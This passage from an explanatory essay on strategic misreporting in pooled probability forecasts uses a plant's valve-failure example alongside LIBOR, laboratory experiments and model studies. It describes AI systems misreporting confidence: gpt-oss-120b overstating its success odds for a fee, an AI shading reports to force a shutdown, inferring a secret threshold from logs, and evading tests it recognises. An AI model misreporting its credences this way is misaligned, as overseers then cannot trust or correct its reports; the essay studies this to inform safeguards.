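When both sources correct, the pool is too high, and how much this matters depends on the use. By squared error, a pool of 1.00 is still closer to 0.94 than the honest average of 0.80 is. By the logarithmic score it is far worse, since the valve holds one time in 17 and the penalty for calling that impossible is infinite. The second correction can also change a decision that honest reports would have got right. If the plant scraps a valve without inspecting it once the pooled probability passes 0.97, honest reports and a single correction both lead to an inspection, which is what a probability of 0.94 calls for,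 but two corrections lead the plant to scrap the valve under either rule.

Correction does more damage if the sources wrongly believe their evidence is independent. If the vibration sensor and the operator's inspection both picked up the same loose bolt and nothing else, the correct probability is 0.80, which is what averaging their honest reports gives.

The AI and the operator have no conflict here, so under the linear pool they only need to coordinate on two reports that average 0.94. If the operator sees the AI's report of 1 first, the operator reports 0.88 and the pool is right. The pool is also right if the two talk beforehand and both report their revised credence of 0.94.

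The sources could also agree on a convention in advance. Under the logarithmic pool, with two sources and a prior of 0.5, each source can square its own odds before reporting. If both are at 0.80, or 4 to 1, both report 16 to 1 and the pool is 0.94. This works for any pair of credences, and neither source needs to know the other's. Under the linear pool it works only sometimes. If the operator's inspection leaves the operator at 0.5, the correct answer is the AI's 0.80, but the reported probabilities average 0.72.

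### Voters who want the same result

Political scientists found this problem in voting. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority is more likely than any single member to pick the better of two options. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, pointed out that most proofs assume everyone votes "sincerely", for the option their own information favours. They showed that sincere voting need not be rational, even when all voters want the same thing.

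For example, three inspectors might vote on whether to replace a valve. The valve is equally likely to be faulty or sound, and replacing a sound valve is as bad as keeping a faulty one. Each inspector runs a separate test, which flags 60% of faulty valves and 10% of sound ones. An inspector whose test comes back clean thinks the valve has a 31% chance of being faulty, so a sincere vote is to keep it.

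1. A single vote changes the result only if the other two inspectors split. In every other case, the inspector can ignore the consequences of the vote because it has none.
2. If the others vote sincerely, a split means that one of them got a flag and the other a clean test.
3. An inspector with a clean test should therefore vote as if the group had one flag and two clean tests. That combination has a probability of $0.6\times0.4\times0.4=0.096$ for a faulty valve and $0.1\times0.9\times0.9=0.081$ for a sound one, whichever inspector has the flag.
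4. The valve is then 54% likely to be faulty, and the inspector does better by voting to replace it, against the evidence of their own test.

So sincere voting is not an equilibrium. Acemoglu (2017), in *Political Economy Lecture 3*, describes the same reasoning in a jury. A juror whose vote is decisive can infer that the others voted to convict, which is good evidence of guilt.

What happens next depends on how many inspectors follow the argument.

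| Voting | Share of correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Majority rule, all three sincere | 81% |
| Majority rule, one inspector always votes to replace | 82.5% |
| Majority rule, all three always vote to replace | 50% |
| One vote is enough to replace, all three sincere | 83% |

One insincere vote improves the decision slightly. If all three inspectors work through the steps alone and act on them, the votes carry no information and the group does no better than a coin toss. The last row gives the best result without any insincere votes. When a rule already makes the best possible use of sincere votes, voters who all want the same result can't improve it by voting insincerely. If people who agree on the goal have an incentive to vote insincerely, that is therefore a sign that the pooler has picked the wrong rule.

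Uncertainty about the other voters weakens the argument. Acharya and Meirowitz (2014), in *Sincere Voting in Large Elections*, say that in the original model, sincere voting remains an equilibrium in large electorates only when the evidence is equally reliable for both options. They add an unknown number of voters who don't care about the result. A near-tie is then mainly a sign that many people voted at random and gives little information about which option is better, so a voter's own evidence counts again. They prove that almost any setting of this kind is arbitrarily close to one in which sincere voting is an equilibrium, once the electorate is large enough. The proof requires the indifferent voters to split their votes in just the right proportions, and it doesn't cover a pool of two or three sources because it requires a large electorate.

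Still, a source that is unsure what the others will report should also correct less in a pool. If the AI thinks the operator is equally likely to report 0.80 or 1, its best report under the linear pool is 0.98 instead of 1.

### AI forecasts that lean against human error

An AI might also correct for the mistakes of the people in the pool. Suppose the plant's records show that when this operator says 0.10, valves fail 20% of the time. An AI with a credence of 0.40 can offset this bias by reporting 0.50. The equal-weight linear pool is then 0.30, the same as if the operator had said 0.20 and the AI had reported its credence, and the plant shuts down.

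Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, give a theoretical reason to want AI errors that run opposite to human ones. In their model, a decision-maker has a human forecast of known quality and an AI forecast of unknown quality, and looks for a way to use both that can't turn out worse than using the human forecast alone. They start with the AI's *residual*, the part of its forecast that the human forecast doesn't predict, and add a small multiple of it to the human forecast. This is certain to help if the AI's forecast tracks the truth at least a little and the two forecasts' errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. If the errors are positively correlated, the decision-maker can be sure of a gain only if

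$$\gamma < \delta\cdot\frac{\text{error variance of the human forecast}}{\text{total variance of the human forecast}},$$

where $\delta$ is the weakest link between the AI's forecast and the truth that the decision-maker considers possible, and $\gamma$ is the strongest possible link between the two errors (both measured as covariances). The more the AI shares the human's mistakes, the better it has to be, or the worse the human has to be.

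They then measured the correlation between human and AI errors on two real datasets. The first had 7,383 forecasts by human experts on 181 questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. The second had people's predictions of the effect sizes in 43 social science survey experiments. With an ordinary prompt, the correlation was 0.96 on ForecastBench, using GPT-5, and 0.22 on the survey experiments, using GPT-5-mini.

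Byun and Wilder tried several prompts to reverse this. One told the model to guess whether people were too high or too low and to err deliberately on the other side of the truth. Another asked for an "unreasonable" forecast in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and dataset produced a negative correlation, which was −0.34 for the "unreasonable" prompt on the survey experiments. The prompt that asked for opposite errors did not produce a negative correlation on either dataset.

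| Survey experiments | GPT-5-mini's squared error | Squared error of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.0285 | 0.00510 |
| "Unreasonable" prompt | 0.0351 | 0.00490 |

The human forecasts alone, after recalibration, had an error of 0.00524. So the AI got worse and the combination got slightly better, as a defender of well-meant misreporting would predict. But this is one case in 12, and the gain is about 4% of a small error.

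The ForecastBench results are harder to use. The human experts' squared error was 0.514 and GPT-5's was 0.451, whereas always answering 0.5 would give 0.25. Errors that large may come from a problem in the data or the scoring. A prompt that showed the model a summary of the human forecasts and asked it to correct for their likely error raised the correlation to 0.995, perhaps because the model stayed close to the numbers it had seen. Byun and Wilder also tested whether a combination fitted on some topics works on others, and the results varied a good deal by topic. An AI that learned to correct for an operator's errors about valves could easily apply the same correction to pumps, where the operator doesn't make those errors.

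Their construction also bears on who should correct. If an AI adds or subtracts a fixed multiple of the human forecast, its residual doesn't change, because the residual leaves out whatever the human forecast predicts. A decision-maker who combines forecasts this way therefore gains nothing from the shift, and the AI helps only by contributing information the human lacks.

A shifted AI number might also help people judge better later. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 300 novices looked at images of white blood cells and judged the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They first made 100 judgments and learned the right answer after each one. In the next 100 trials, they saw an AI's answer after giving their own. Finally, they worked without the AI or feedback. The AI was the same neural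 network for everyone and was right about 94% of the time. One group of 100 saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for a system that accurate. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, mostly close to 0 or 1, and the rest saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the group that saw the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies, fell from about 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' hardly changed. All three groups' accuracy at classifying cells rose by about three or four percentage points, with no clear difference between them. The participants seem to have learned to be less certain in general, rather than which cells are hard.

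This is weaker support for deliberate misreporting than the title suggests. The network was overcautious because its developers had trained it on human probability judgments, and nobody shifted its output to help the learners. The participants were online novices who did one task and were tested in the same session. The paper also cites earlier evidence that people who have the AI's help while deciding can decide *more* accurately when it displays more extreme probabilities. A source that wanted to help would have to know whether it was teaching the operator or informing this week's decision, because the two could require opposite shifts.

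### Plain credences and an open correction

The opposing view is that sources should report their credences and leave every correction to the pooler, who can make it once and in public. This often loses nothing. If both sources would apply the same formula, such as the two-source convention of squaring the odds, the pooler can apply it to their honest reports and get the same result.

Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018), in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, set out how little the pooler needs. When the sources have independent evidence and a shared prior $\mu$, the correct combined odds are

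$$\frac{P}{1-P}=\left(\frac{1-\mu}{\mu}\right)^{n-1}\frac{r_1}{1-r_1}\cdots\frac{r_n}{1-r_n}.$$

The pooler has to know the prior, but nothing else about the evidence. In the running example, where the AI is at 0.40 and the operator at 0.10, the average is 0.25 whatever the prior failure rate is. If the two have independent evidence, though, the correct figure depends heavily on that rate.

| Usual failure rate | Correct combined probability | Shut down at 0.30? |
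|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.58 | Yes |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 0.20 | 0.23 | No |
| 0.50 | 0.07 | No |

If valves like this one fail 5% of the time, the operator's 0.10 is a mild alarm that reinforces the other one, but if they fail 20% of the time, it is reassuring.

Plain reports also let the pooler check the sources. If an AI reports its credence, the valve should fail in about 40% of the weeks in which it reports 0.40. An AI that reports 0.50 to offset a biased operator will appear to overstate the risk by 0.10. An AI with a stake of $0.4s$ in a higher pool would also report 0.50, as would one that wants a shutdown when the operator is at 0.10. The pooler can't tell the three apart from their reports, so any rule that excuses the helpful AI also excuses the others. A proper score on the AI's own report penalises all three equally.

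A corrected report also works only with the rule it was designed for. If the plant hires a more careful operator, changes the weights, or uses the AI's figure alone to plan maintenance, the 0.50 is wrong. If the pooler discovers the operator's bias and doubles the operator's low reports while the AI is still offsetting them, the pool becomes 0.35 instead of 0.30.

### A recommendation beside the credence

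Letting sources correct for the rule's errors makes the most sense when they know something the pooler doesn't. In Arieli and colleagues' model, the sources know the prior and the pooler does not. The pooler can guess, for instance by treating the average of two reports as the prior. This rule keeps the expected squared error within 0.026 of what someone with all the evidence would achieve, and no rule can guarantee a gap smaller than about 0.0225. But in the running example it gives 0.18, which is badly wrong if the usual failure rate is 0.05. With two reports of 0.80 it returns 0.80, so it misses the correction the sources wanted to make. Arieli and colleagues also prove that, as the number of sources grows, no rule based on the reports alone can guarantee much better than always answering 0.5.

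Sources may also know how their evidence overlaps. The AI may know that it and the operator read the same inspection log, which the formula for independent evidence would count twice. The formula also double-counts evidence if the sources have already talked. If both have revised their credences to 0.94, it gives 0.996. A pooler who wants to correct the reports therefore has to ask what each source concluded before hearing from the others.

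Some poolers won't or can't change the rule, because a contract or old software fixes it. An AI that reports 0.80 to such a pooler knows that the plant will act on 0.80 when the evidence supports 0.94. Advocates of plain credences have to accept some bad decisions in exchange for reports that people can trust, and the harm from those decisions isn't always small.

Neither side has to give up much if the source can send two numbers. The AI would report a credence of 0.80, which the pooler would add to the pool and use to score the AI. The AI would also recommend a pooled probability of 0.94 and explain that the vibration and the seal are independent and half the batch fails. The pooler could check this reason before acting on it, and later compare the recommended probabilities with the outcomes. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* proposes a similar separation for teaching. It argues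 that the benefit of miscalibration "does not license covertly misreporting model uncertainty", so the calibrated probability should stay available and any altered signal should be declared.

The two numbers have to be separate fields, since a fixed average ignores any explanation attached to a shifted report.

A source with a stake can slant its recommendation, but it has to back the number with a claim about the prior, the overlap of the evidence or another source's bias, and people at the plant can investigate that claim. The arrangement fails if the pooler habitually adopts the recommendation without checking, because the recommendation then replaces the report as the number that counts. It also does little good if nobody has the authority to depart from the rule. Some errors remain whichever number the pooler uses. Arieli and colleagues describe two sources whose evidence is worthless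 separately and conclusive together. Both honestly report 0.5 and have no reason to recommend anything else, so they can reach the right answer only by showing each other their evidence.

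## Evidence on whether sources who know the rule exploit it

The best-reply formulas describe sources that know the rule, work out the most useful report and send it. Real sources might dislike lying, misjudge one another or never think about the rule. Evidence on what they actually do comes from a banking scandal in which investigators could read the participants' messages, from laboratory experiments with people, and from recent tests of language models.

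### Banks that reported their own borrowing costs

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was for decades a reference rate for loans, mortgages and derivatives. A 2012 review for the British government estimated that contracts worth \$300 trillion or more were tied to it. Every working day, a panel of large banks reported the interest rates at which they could borrow from other banks. These reports were rates, not probabilities, so the theorems about credences don't apply directly. But as at the plant, a fixed, public rule combined the reports into one number, and the sources had a financial stake in the result.

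For the US dollar, the panel had 16 banks during most of the years that regulators later examined. The rule dropped the four highest and four lowest reports and averaged the other eight. This kept any one bank from moving the average far with an absurd report, but it wasn't enough protection, as an example with eight banks shows. Suppose their honest rates run from 2.50% to 2.64% in steps of 0.02 percentage points, and the rule drops the top two and the bottom two.

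| Reports | Plain average | Trimmed average |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | 2.570% | 2.570% |
| Bank at 2.60% reports 2.50% | 2.558% | 2.550% |
| Bank at 2.60% reports 1.00% | 2.370% | 2.550% |
| Banks at 2.58% and 2.60% both report 2.50% | 2.548% | 2.530% |

In the second row the rule drops the false report, but the result still falls. The bank's honest 2.60% was one of the four rates in the middle. Once the bank moves to the bottom, the 2.52% that the rule would have dropped is included in the average. Trimming limits the effect of a huge lie, but this small lie has more effect than it would under a plain average. A median would also have fallen to 2.55%.

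The shift is two basis points (0.02 percentage points). A trader due to pay three months' interest at LIBOR on \$10 billion saves \$250,000 for each basis point the rate falls, so this lie would be worth \$500,000. Nobody scored the reports, so the only deterrent was the risk of getting caught.

Britain's Financial Services Authority found that derivatives traders at Barclays made at least 257 requests for particular submissions to LIBOR and its euro equivalent between 2005 and 2009, and that 173 of them concerned the dollar rate. Some of the requests came from traders at other banks, as in the table's last row. Barclays also had a reason to misreport that did not depend on the pooled rate. Individual submissions were public, and during the financial crisis a high one suggested that other banks doubted Barclays' health, so managers had the submitters lower their figures to avoid bad press.

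Barclays paid about £290 million to British and American authorities in June 2012. UBS paid about \$1.5 billion that December, and Deutsche Bank paid \$2.5 billion in 2015. The size of the distortion to LIBOR is uncertain because nobody knows what honest submissions would have been. The economist Thomas Youle, who modelled the banks' submissions as a game, estimated that LIBOR was about 8 basis points too low during the crisis. That error would be small in a forecast but is large when applied to trillions of dollars.

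Court cases showed how hard it is to prove such a report false. A submission answered a hypothetical question, and several answers might be defensible on the same morning. In 2022 an American appeals court overturned the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders because prosecutors hadn't shown that the bank could not have borrowed at the rates it submitted. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction of Tom Hayes, a former UBS trader, ruling that the judge should have let the jury decide whether a submission influenced by trading interests was a genuine answer.

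As with a LIBOR submission, an inspector could not prove a single reported probability false, even if an AI reported 0.50 with a credence of 0.40. Unlike a LIBOR submission, a long record of these reports can be checked for calibration, because the valve eventually fails or doesn't. Regulators instead replaced the dollar LIBOR submissions with a benchmark based on records of actual transactions, and the main dollar panel closed in 2023.

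The LIBOR case shows that professionals will exploit a known pooling rule for years, even one designed to resist outliers, when small movements are worth a lot. It provides little evidence of how common this is when stakes are modest, because investigators looked where they already suspected misconduct.

### Forecasters who want to look well informed

Many forecasters care less about one decision than about their reputation, which determines how much weight they get later. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, analyse an expert who receives private evidence and sends a message to an evaluator. The evaluator later learns what happened and draws the most reasonable conclusion about how good the expert's information is, whereas Roughgarden and Schrijvers' model updates the expert's weight by a fixed formula.

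They prove that the expert can't be fully honest in equilibrium, except in finely balanced cases. If the evaluator took every message at face value, some kinds of evidence would make the expert look better on average than others, and the expert would claim to have one of those kinds. In their main examples, the expert shades the report towards what everybody already expected, because an extreme forecast suggests poor information. But experts exaggerate if they know how good they are and the evaluator expects a finished forecast instead of raw evidence, because better-informed experts tend to hold more extreme views.

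Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested this at Bocconi University with balls that have a coloured shell and a hidden core, either blue or orange. The core's colour stands for the event to forecast. Each ball comes from one of two equally likely urns. In the informative urn the shell always matches the core, and in the other the shell's colour is unrelated to the core's. A reporter who sees only the shell tells an evaluator "blue" or "orange". The evaluator then sees the core and rates the chance that the ball came from the informative urn. The reporter earns money in proportion to that rating.

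To keep the game simple, Meloso and colleagues let reporters lie only after seeing an orange shell, the less expected colour. They varied how unexpected orange was by making 6 in 10 cores blue in one treatment and 8 in 10 in the other.

When 6 of 10 cores are blue, a reporter who sees an orange shell should think the core is orange with probability two thirds. Saying "orange" is the best way to look informed, at least to an evaluator who trusts reports. When 8 of 10 cores are blue, the core is more likely to be blue despite the orange shell, so the reporter looks better on average by saying "blue".

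| After an orange shell | 6 in 10 cores blue | 8 in 10 cores blue |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the core is blue | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Expected rating for the truth, from a trusting evaluator | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Expected rating for saying "blue", from a trusting evaluator | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Truthful plans, human evaluators | 49% | 37% |
| Truthful plans, computer that trusts every report | 66% | 34% |
| Truthful plans, computer that learns from experience | 47% | 37% |

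The last three rows show what reporters chose after gaining experience with the task. More certainty about the event led to more lying, as the theory predicts. But half of the plans were dishonest even when honesty could have been an equilibrium. An evaluator who assumes that everybody says "blue" learns nothing from the word and leaves the rating at 0.50 whatever the core turns out to be. A truthful reporter can expect only 0.44, so the evaluator's distrust gives reporters a reason to lie, which in turn justifies the distrust. When Meloso and colleagues replaced the human evaluators with a program that believed every report, honesty rose by 17 percentage points in the 6-in-10 treatment. A program that started agnostic and learned from the reports made no difference to honesty.

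Individual behavior varied widely around the averages. About 41% of the reporters lied most of the time in both treatments, and 30% told the truth most of the time in both, even when honesty cost them money. Only 15% switched between lying and honesty as the incentives changed. A pooler who assumes that every source plays the equilibrium would therefore misread many of the honest ones.

The evaluators also misjudged the reporters. They gave a wrong "blue" report an average rating of 35% in the 6-in-10 treatment and 30% in the 8-in-10 treatment. Given how often reporters lied, the ratings should have been about 40% and 44%. A wrong "blue" should count less against a reporter's information when lying is common, because the reporter may have seen an orange shell and lied about it. The evaluators seem to have treated accurate reports as honest and inaccurate reports as lies. This mistake reduced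 the reward for lying, but not by enough to make honesty the better strategy in the 8-in-10 treatment.

This experiment had one reporter, one evaluator and no pooled number, so it doesn't measure exaggeration against an average. It is relevant, though, to the idea of weighting sources by reputation. At the plant, an operator who cares about reputation may notice a worrying gauge reading and still report the usual failure rate, because the valve will probably hold and a warning would then look foolish. If the AI's developers select it for looking reliable, it may learn the same habit. The pooled probability would then be too close to the usual rate, the opposite of the error that exaggeration causes. Medians and phantom reports can't correct this, because the sources withhold the evidence before their reports are pooled.

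Meloso and colleagues conclude that firms should trust expert advice more when the outcome is very uncertain, and should explicitly reward accuracy instead of relying on the expert's reputation. Hanson, Oprea and Porter found in a laboratory market that other participants can sometimes offset a misreport, but those traders could make money by doing so, whereas an evaluator who misjudges a reporter's honesty has no rival to correct the mistake.

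### A language model that earns a fee when people trust it

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an AI whose stated confidence determines whether a user relies on it. The user has a task worth 1 if it succeeds. She can do it herself, which always works but takes effort worth 0.50, or pay the AI a fee of 0.10 to try. Using the AI is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 0.60. The AI knows its chance is either 0.85 or 0.15 and reports one of those two figures. It collects the fee whether or not it succeeds. They play two rounds, and the user learns how the AI performed only if she used it.

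Honest reporting can't be an equilibrium in this game. If the user believed that the AI was honest, she would attribute a failure after a report of 0.85 to bad luck. The AI would then overstate its chances, because it would face no penalty for doing so. The theory also allows the AI to understate its chances in some cases, to avoid a test it expects to fail. This is the problem of a shutdown hiding the outcome, but here it arises only when the user thinks that fewer than half of AIs are honest.

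Arghal and colleagues described the game to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. They gave the model its true chance of success, so any gap between that figure and its report could not come from an error in estimating its own ability. They varied how much the user trusted the AI's honesty and ability, and how much the first round's fee counted relative to the second's. Across 4,000 answers, the model reported 0.85 on 56% of the tasks where its chance was 0.15, but reported 0.15 on fewer than 2% of the easy tasks, where its chance was 0.85.

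The table shows the share of hard tasks on which the source overstated its chances of success. The researchers simulated the user as a perfect reasoner, so they could work out how much overstatement would make her stop trusting the source.

| State of the user's trust | First round counts for 5% | 25% | 45% | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives a failure | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| Would not survive a failure | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
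| Too low for her to use the AI at all | 38% | 50% | 46% | 53% |

In equilibrium, the AI would overstate on every hard task in the first row. In the second row, it would overstate on about 57% of them until the first round's weight reached a little under half, and on all of them above that weight. The model overstated more often when the first round counted most, so its reports responded to the incentive. It overstated less than a perfect strategist would, mainly because it misjudged the user. When she was certain to hand over the task after a high report, it put the chance at 68% on average.

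In the cases in the bottom row, no report could benefit the model, yet it still claimed high confidence on nearly half of the hard tasks. It may not have detected that the user could not be persuaded, but a good part of the headline 56% seems not to depend on whether lying benefits the model.

The prompt described the model as a strategic agent whose report need not match the truth, which probably contributed to the overstatement. Different wordings of the same game, with the same model, gave overstatement rates between 56% and 86%. Arghal and colleagues based their main results on the wording with the lowest rate. They left out results from a version that stated only the payoffs, because in that version the model often assumed that a dishonest agent always reports the opposite of the truth.

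They also tried real tasks, using 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions on which the model had to judge its own chances of being right. When asked plainly, it gave an average confidence of 0.82 and was right 73% of the time. In the game, it gave 0.86 and was right 67% of the time. The loss of information in its reports matters more than the rise in the average. With plain questions, its confidence was 0.29 higher on right answers than on wrong ones. In the game, the difference was only 0.14, and more than half of its reports were exactly 1. The researchers could not explain why its accuracy fell, so only part of the wider gap between confidence and accuracy is clearly a change in reporting.

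A pooler can calculate the chance of success behind such reports. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy and the AI follows the measured pattern, reporting 0.85 on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones. Then only about 64% of its high reports come from easy tasks, and the chance of success behind a report of 0.85 is about 0.60. The chance behind a report of 0.15 is about 0.18. Someone who knows the pattern can discount the high reports, which a fixed average would not do, but can't tell which of them are false. Arghal and colleagues calculate that the overstatement eliminates 68% of what the user would have gained from an honest AI, and that 71% of that loss would remain even if she knew exactly how often the AI overstates.

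The study tests one model, which is well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, with a simulated user. The AI reports alone, so it never has to estimate how far a false report would shift a pooled probability.

### Working it out, doing it for a reward, doing it unasked

A capable model can probably find the influential report if asked to. The reasoning models in *Truthful AI Advisors* worked out exact equilibrium messages when told how coarse the messages should be. In the Confidence Game, gpt-oss-120b stated the payoff it expected from each report before choosing one. When the two payoffs differed, it chose the report with the higher one 95% of the time. Its errors came from mispredicting the user. When reports are averaged, a source has to predict only the other source's report to find its own best one, and a rough guess is often good enough. If the AI at the plant wrongly expects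 the operator to report 0.20 instead of 0.10, it reports 0.60 instead of 0.70, and the pool is still 0.35, above the shutdown threshold.

There is also evidence that models misreport when a prompt promises them a payoff for it, but the 0.10 fee was only a number in the prompt, not a training reward. Arghal and colleagues cite research in which models optimised on users' feedback learned to manipulate those users, so a training reward can produce misleading behaviour. That research concerned conversations, however, not probabilities pooled by a rule. Byun and Wilder's prompts mostly failed to push forecasts in the intended direction, so a model can follow an instruction to shift its numbers and still shift them badly.

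None of these experiments shows a deployed system strategically misreporting its forecasts without a prompt that sets up the incentive, as the prompt in the Confidence Game did. The model was also overconfident on plain mathematics questions, but it had nobody to influence there, so that overconfidence looks like ordinary error.

A plant could test for strategic reporting directly, because a strategic report depends on things that an honest one ignores. Suppose the plant runs the same AI twice on the same sensor data, with the operator's probability at 0.10, and tells it that its weight is 0.50 the first time and 0.75 the second. If its credence is 0.40, an honest AI reports 0.40 both times, while an AI that adjusts its report to bring the pool to 0.40 reports 0.70 and then 0.50. LIBOR investigators couldn't rerun a bank's submission under different conditions, so they had to rely on messages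 between traders. The test would miss an AI that recognises it as a test, or one whose stake raises every report by the same amount.

### Operators who report alongside an AI

The LIBOR submitters and the Bocconi reporters were people, so there is no reason to expect operators as a group to be more honest than machines. But these people weren't trying to outweigh an AI. An operator might feel freer to slightly misreport a number to outweigh a machine than to outweigh a colleague, or might defer to the machine and stop forming a view.

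Doula, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that an AI's statements of uncertainty work as strategic signals, because users gradually form habits of trusting or checking in response to them. In a pilot study, 180 participants received AI recommendations, each with an uncertainty signal, and could accept a recommendation or pay to verify it. When the researchers added feedback on each item and scored participants' decisions, participants verified more and blindly accepted wrong recommendations about half as often. The AI's way of signalling stayed fixed throughout. Participants had no report of their own to send to a pooler, so the study measured their reliance on the AI and couldn't detect attempts to outweigh it.

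Its result still matters for the plant because it suggests that the operator's habits depend on the feedback the plant gives. An operator who learns each week whether the AI was right can use that record to decide whether to move towards its figure or away from it, rather than relying only on a general feeling about machines.

Operators who shade their reports would also change them differently from operators who learn from an AI. Suppose an operator used to report 0.10 in weeks like this one, and the plant then adds an AI that reports 0.40 where the operator can see it. An operator who takes the AI's figure as evidence would move up, perhaps to 0.20, while one who wants to cancel it out would move down towards 0. If operators' reports move away from the AI's after it arrives, and move furthest when the AI's are highest, exaggeration is the more likely explanation. Testing this requires either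 the operators' earlier reports or a second figure that each operator gives before seeing the AI's and that the plant keeps out of the pool.

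## What the choice between the responses depends on

When a pooler expects some sources to exploit the rule, the right response depends mostly on whether the pooler can hide the rule, where a source's stake comes from, how soon anyone learns the outcome, and whether the sources are really separate.

### Can the pooler keep the rule secret?

A source needs to know the rule to work out its best false report, so hiding the rule is an obvious defence. Boutilier argues that hiding the rule weakens the incentive to misreport but does not remove it. A source that is confident enough about where the decision changes will still misreport when its credence is close to that point.

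Suppose the plant shuts down at a pooled probability of 0.30, but the AI knows only that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.20 and 0.40. Its credence is 0.40, the operator reports 0.10, and the weights are equal. Each 0.01 that the AI adds to its report raises the pool by 0.005 and, as far as the AI can tell, raises the chance of a shutdown by 2.5 percentage points. If it gains $B$ from a shutdown, a lie of size $d$ is worth $2.5Bd$ and costs $sd^2$, so the best lie is

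$$d = 1.25\,\frac{B}{s}.$$

With $B = 0.01s$, the AI moves its report by 0.0125. If it knew the threshold, the same stake could justify moving the report by 0.10.

However, when the threshold is secret, the AI tells this small lie at nearly every credence between 0.30 and 0.70, whereas with a known threshold it would lie only at credences between 0.40 and 0.50. If its credence is equally likely to be anywhere in the wider range, the small lies cause only an eighth as many unwarranted shutdowns as the larger lies told under a known threshold. But the small lies are much harder to detect, since it would take about 6,000 weekly outcomes to reveal a steady bias of 0.0125 and about 100 to reveal one of 0.10. Secrecy also helps less as the stake grows. With $B = 0.16s$, the largest lie is 0.40 if the AI knows the threshold and 0.20 if it doesn't.

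A fixed threshold doesn't stay secret for long, because every decision shows whether the pool was above or below it. If the plant ran at 0.29 and closed at 0.31, the AI knows the threshold to within 0.02. An AI with a credence of 0.45 then does best by reporting 0.52, which guarantees a shutdown. Ten past pools scattered at random between 0.20 and 0.40 would, on average, narrow the threshold to an interval less than 0.04 wide. An AI that has the plant's log and knows the weights can find this interval by sorting the past pools.

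The pooler could keep changing the threshold, but then the sources aim at old ones. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) study applicants who alter their features to get a favourable decision. They can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of earlier ones, as students might when universities publish past cutoff scores. In the worst case, a decision-maker who hides the rule makes many times more mistakes than one who publishes it. In some cases the factor is $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is closer to 1 when applicants forget old rules more slowly.

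Publishing can help because the pooler can then predict the lie and allow for it. Suppose the pooler knows that the AI's stake is $0.01s$ and announces a threshold of 0.35. If the operator reports 0.10, the AI needs to report 0.60, which is worthwhile only if its credence is at least 0.50. The plant therefore closes exactly when honest reports would have averaged 0.30 or more, as the pooler wanted. An AI that didn't know the threshold would aim at the wrong number, and the correction would fail. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the extra prediction error from hiding a rule the *price of opacity*, and give a condition under which it is positive and publishing is therefore the better policy.

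A random rule can't leak in the same way. If the pooler draws a new threshold between 0.20 and 0.40 each week, the AI can learn the range but not the next draw. But the plant will sometimes close when it should run, or run when it should close. With the earlier costs of \$120,000 for a shutdown and \$400,000 for an accident, the weekly draw costs an average of \$5,000 when the honest pool is 0.25, compared with \$20,000 if the AI forces a shutdown at a known threshold. However, the draw can cause errors whenever the pool is between 0.20 and 0.40, while an AI with a stake of $0.01s$ forces shutdowns only when the honest pool is between 0.25 and 0.30. If all credences are equally likely, the draw costs about a third more overall than the known threshold, and it costs less only when the stake is above roughly $0.013s$.

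Secrecy also makes the pooler harder to hold to account. An operator who disputes a shutdown can't check whether the manager followed the rule, and a manager with a stake in the outcome could change the rule afterwards. Filing the threshold with a regulator in advance would help with both problems. Secrecy also affects some sources more than others. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes research in which people learn a hidden rule only from cases like their own, so groups that see different cases get unfairly different results. At the plant, the AI can read the whole log while the operator remembers a few recent weeks, so the operator would be at a disadvantage.

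Secrecy therefore suits a pooler who keeps an ordinary average with a proper score, faces small stakes and makes few decisions that sources can study. A pooler who uses a median, or a payment that deducts a known stake, doesn't need it. Secrecy rules out the fifth response, because a source can't correct the errors of a rule it doesn't know. The plant can test whether the rule is still secret by giving a copy of the AI the log without the threshold and asking it to predict the decisions in close cases. The pooler can also look for a cluster of pooled probabilities just above 0.30 and a gap just below, which would suggest that some source has worked out the threshold.

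### Where does the stake come from?

If the scoring itself created a source's stake, the pooler can remove that stake by changing the scoring, and this doesn't take a large budget. When sources are paid for the accuracy of the pooled number, the pooler can score each one on its own report instead. When there is a prize for the best forecaster, the pooler can award it by lottery. When pay stops if the plant closes, the pooler can seal some of the reports.

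Scoring can also give a source a reason to change the outcome. Suppose the operator reports 0.80 and also maintains the valve. Under the quadratic score, the operator earns $0.96s$ if the valve fails and $0.36s$ if it holds, so the operator could gain $0.60s$ by neglecting the valve. Wüthrich and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an employee predicts that a software release will be late and then works to delay it. They cite a 2009 result by Shi and colleagues that removing such incentives may cost the pooler up to $n$ times as much when there are $n$ sources. Scoring people only on events they can't influence is cheaper.

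A third party might also create the stake. For example, a company that sells replacement valves might pay the AI's supplier a commission for every shutdown. The plant can make some bribes unprofitable by paying enough for accuracy, and it can also forbid commissions and audit its suppliers. The pooling rule also affects how much a briber has to pay. Bribing one source always shifts an average somewhat, but a briber who wants a large shift in the plain median of three sources may have to bribe a second one.

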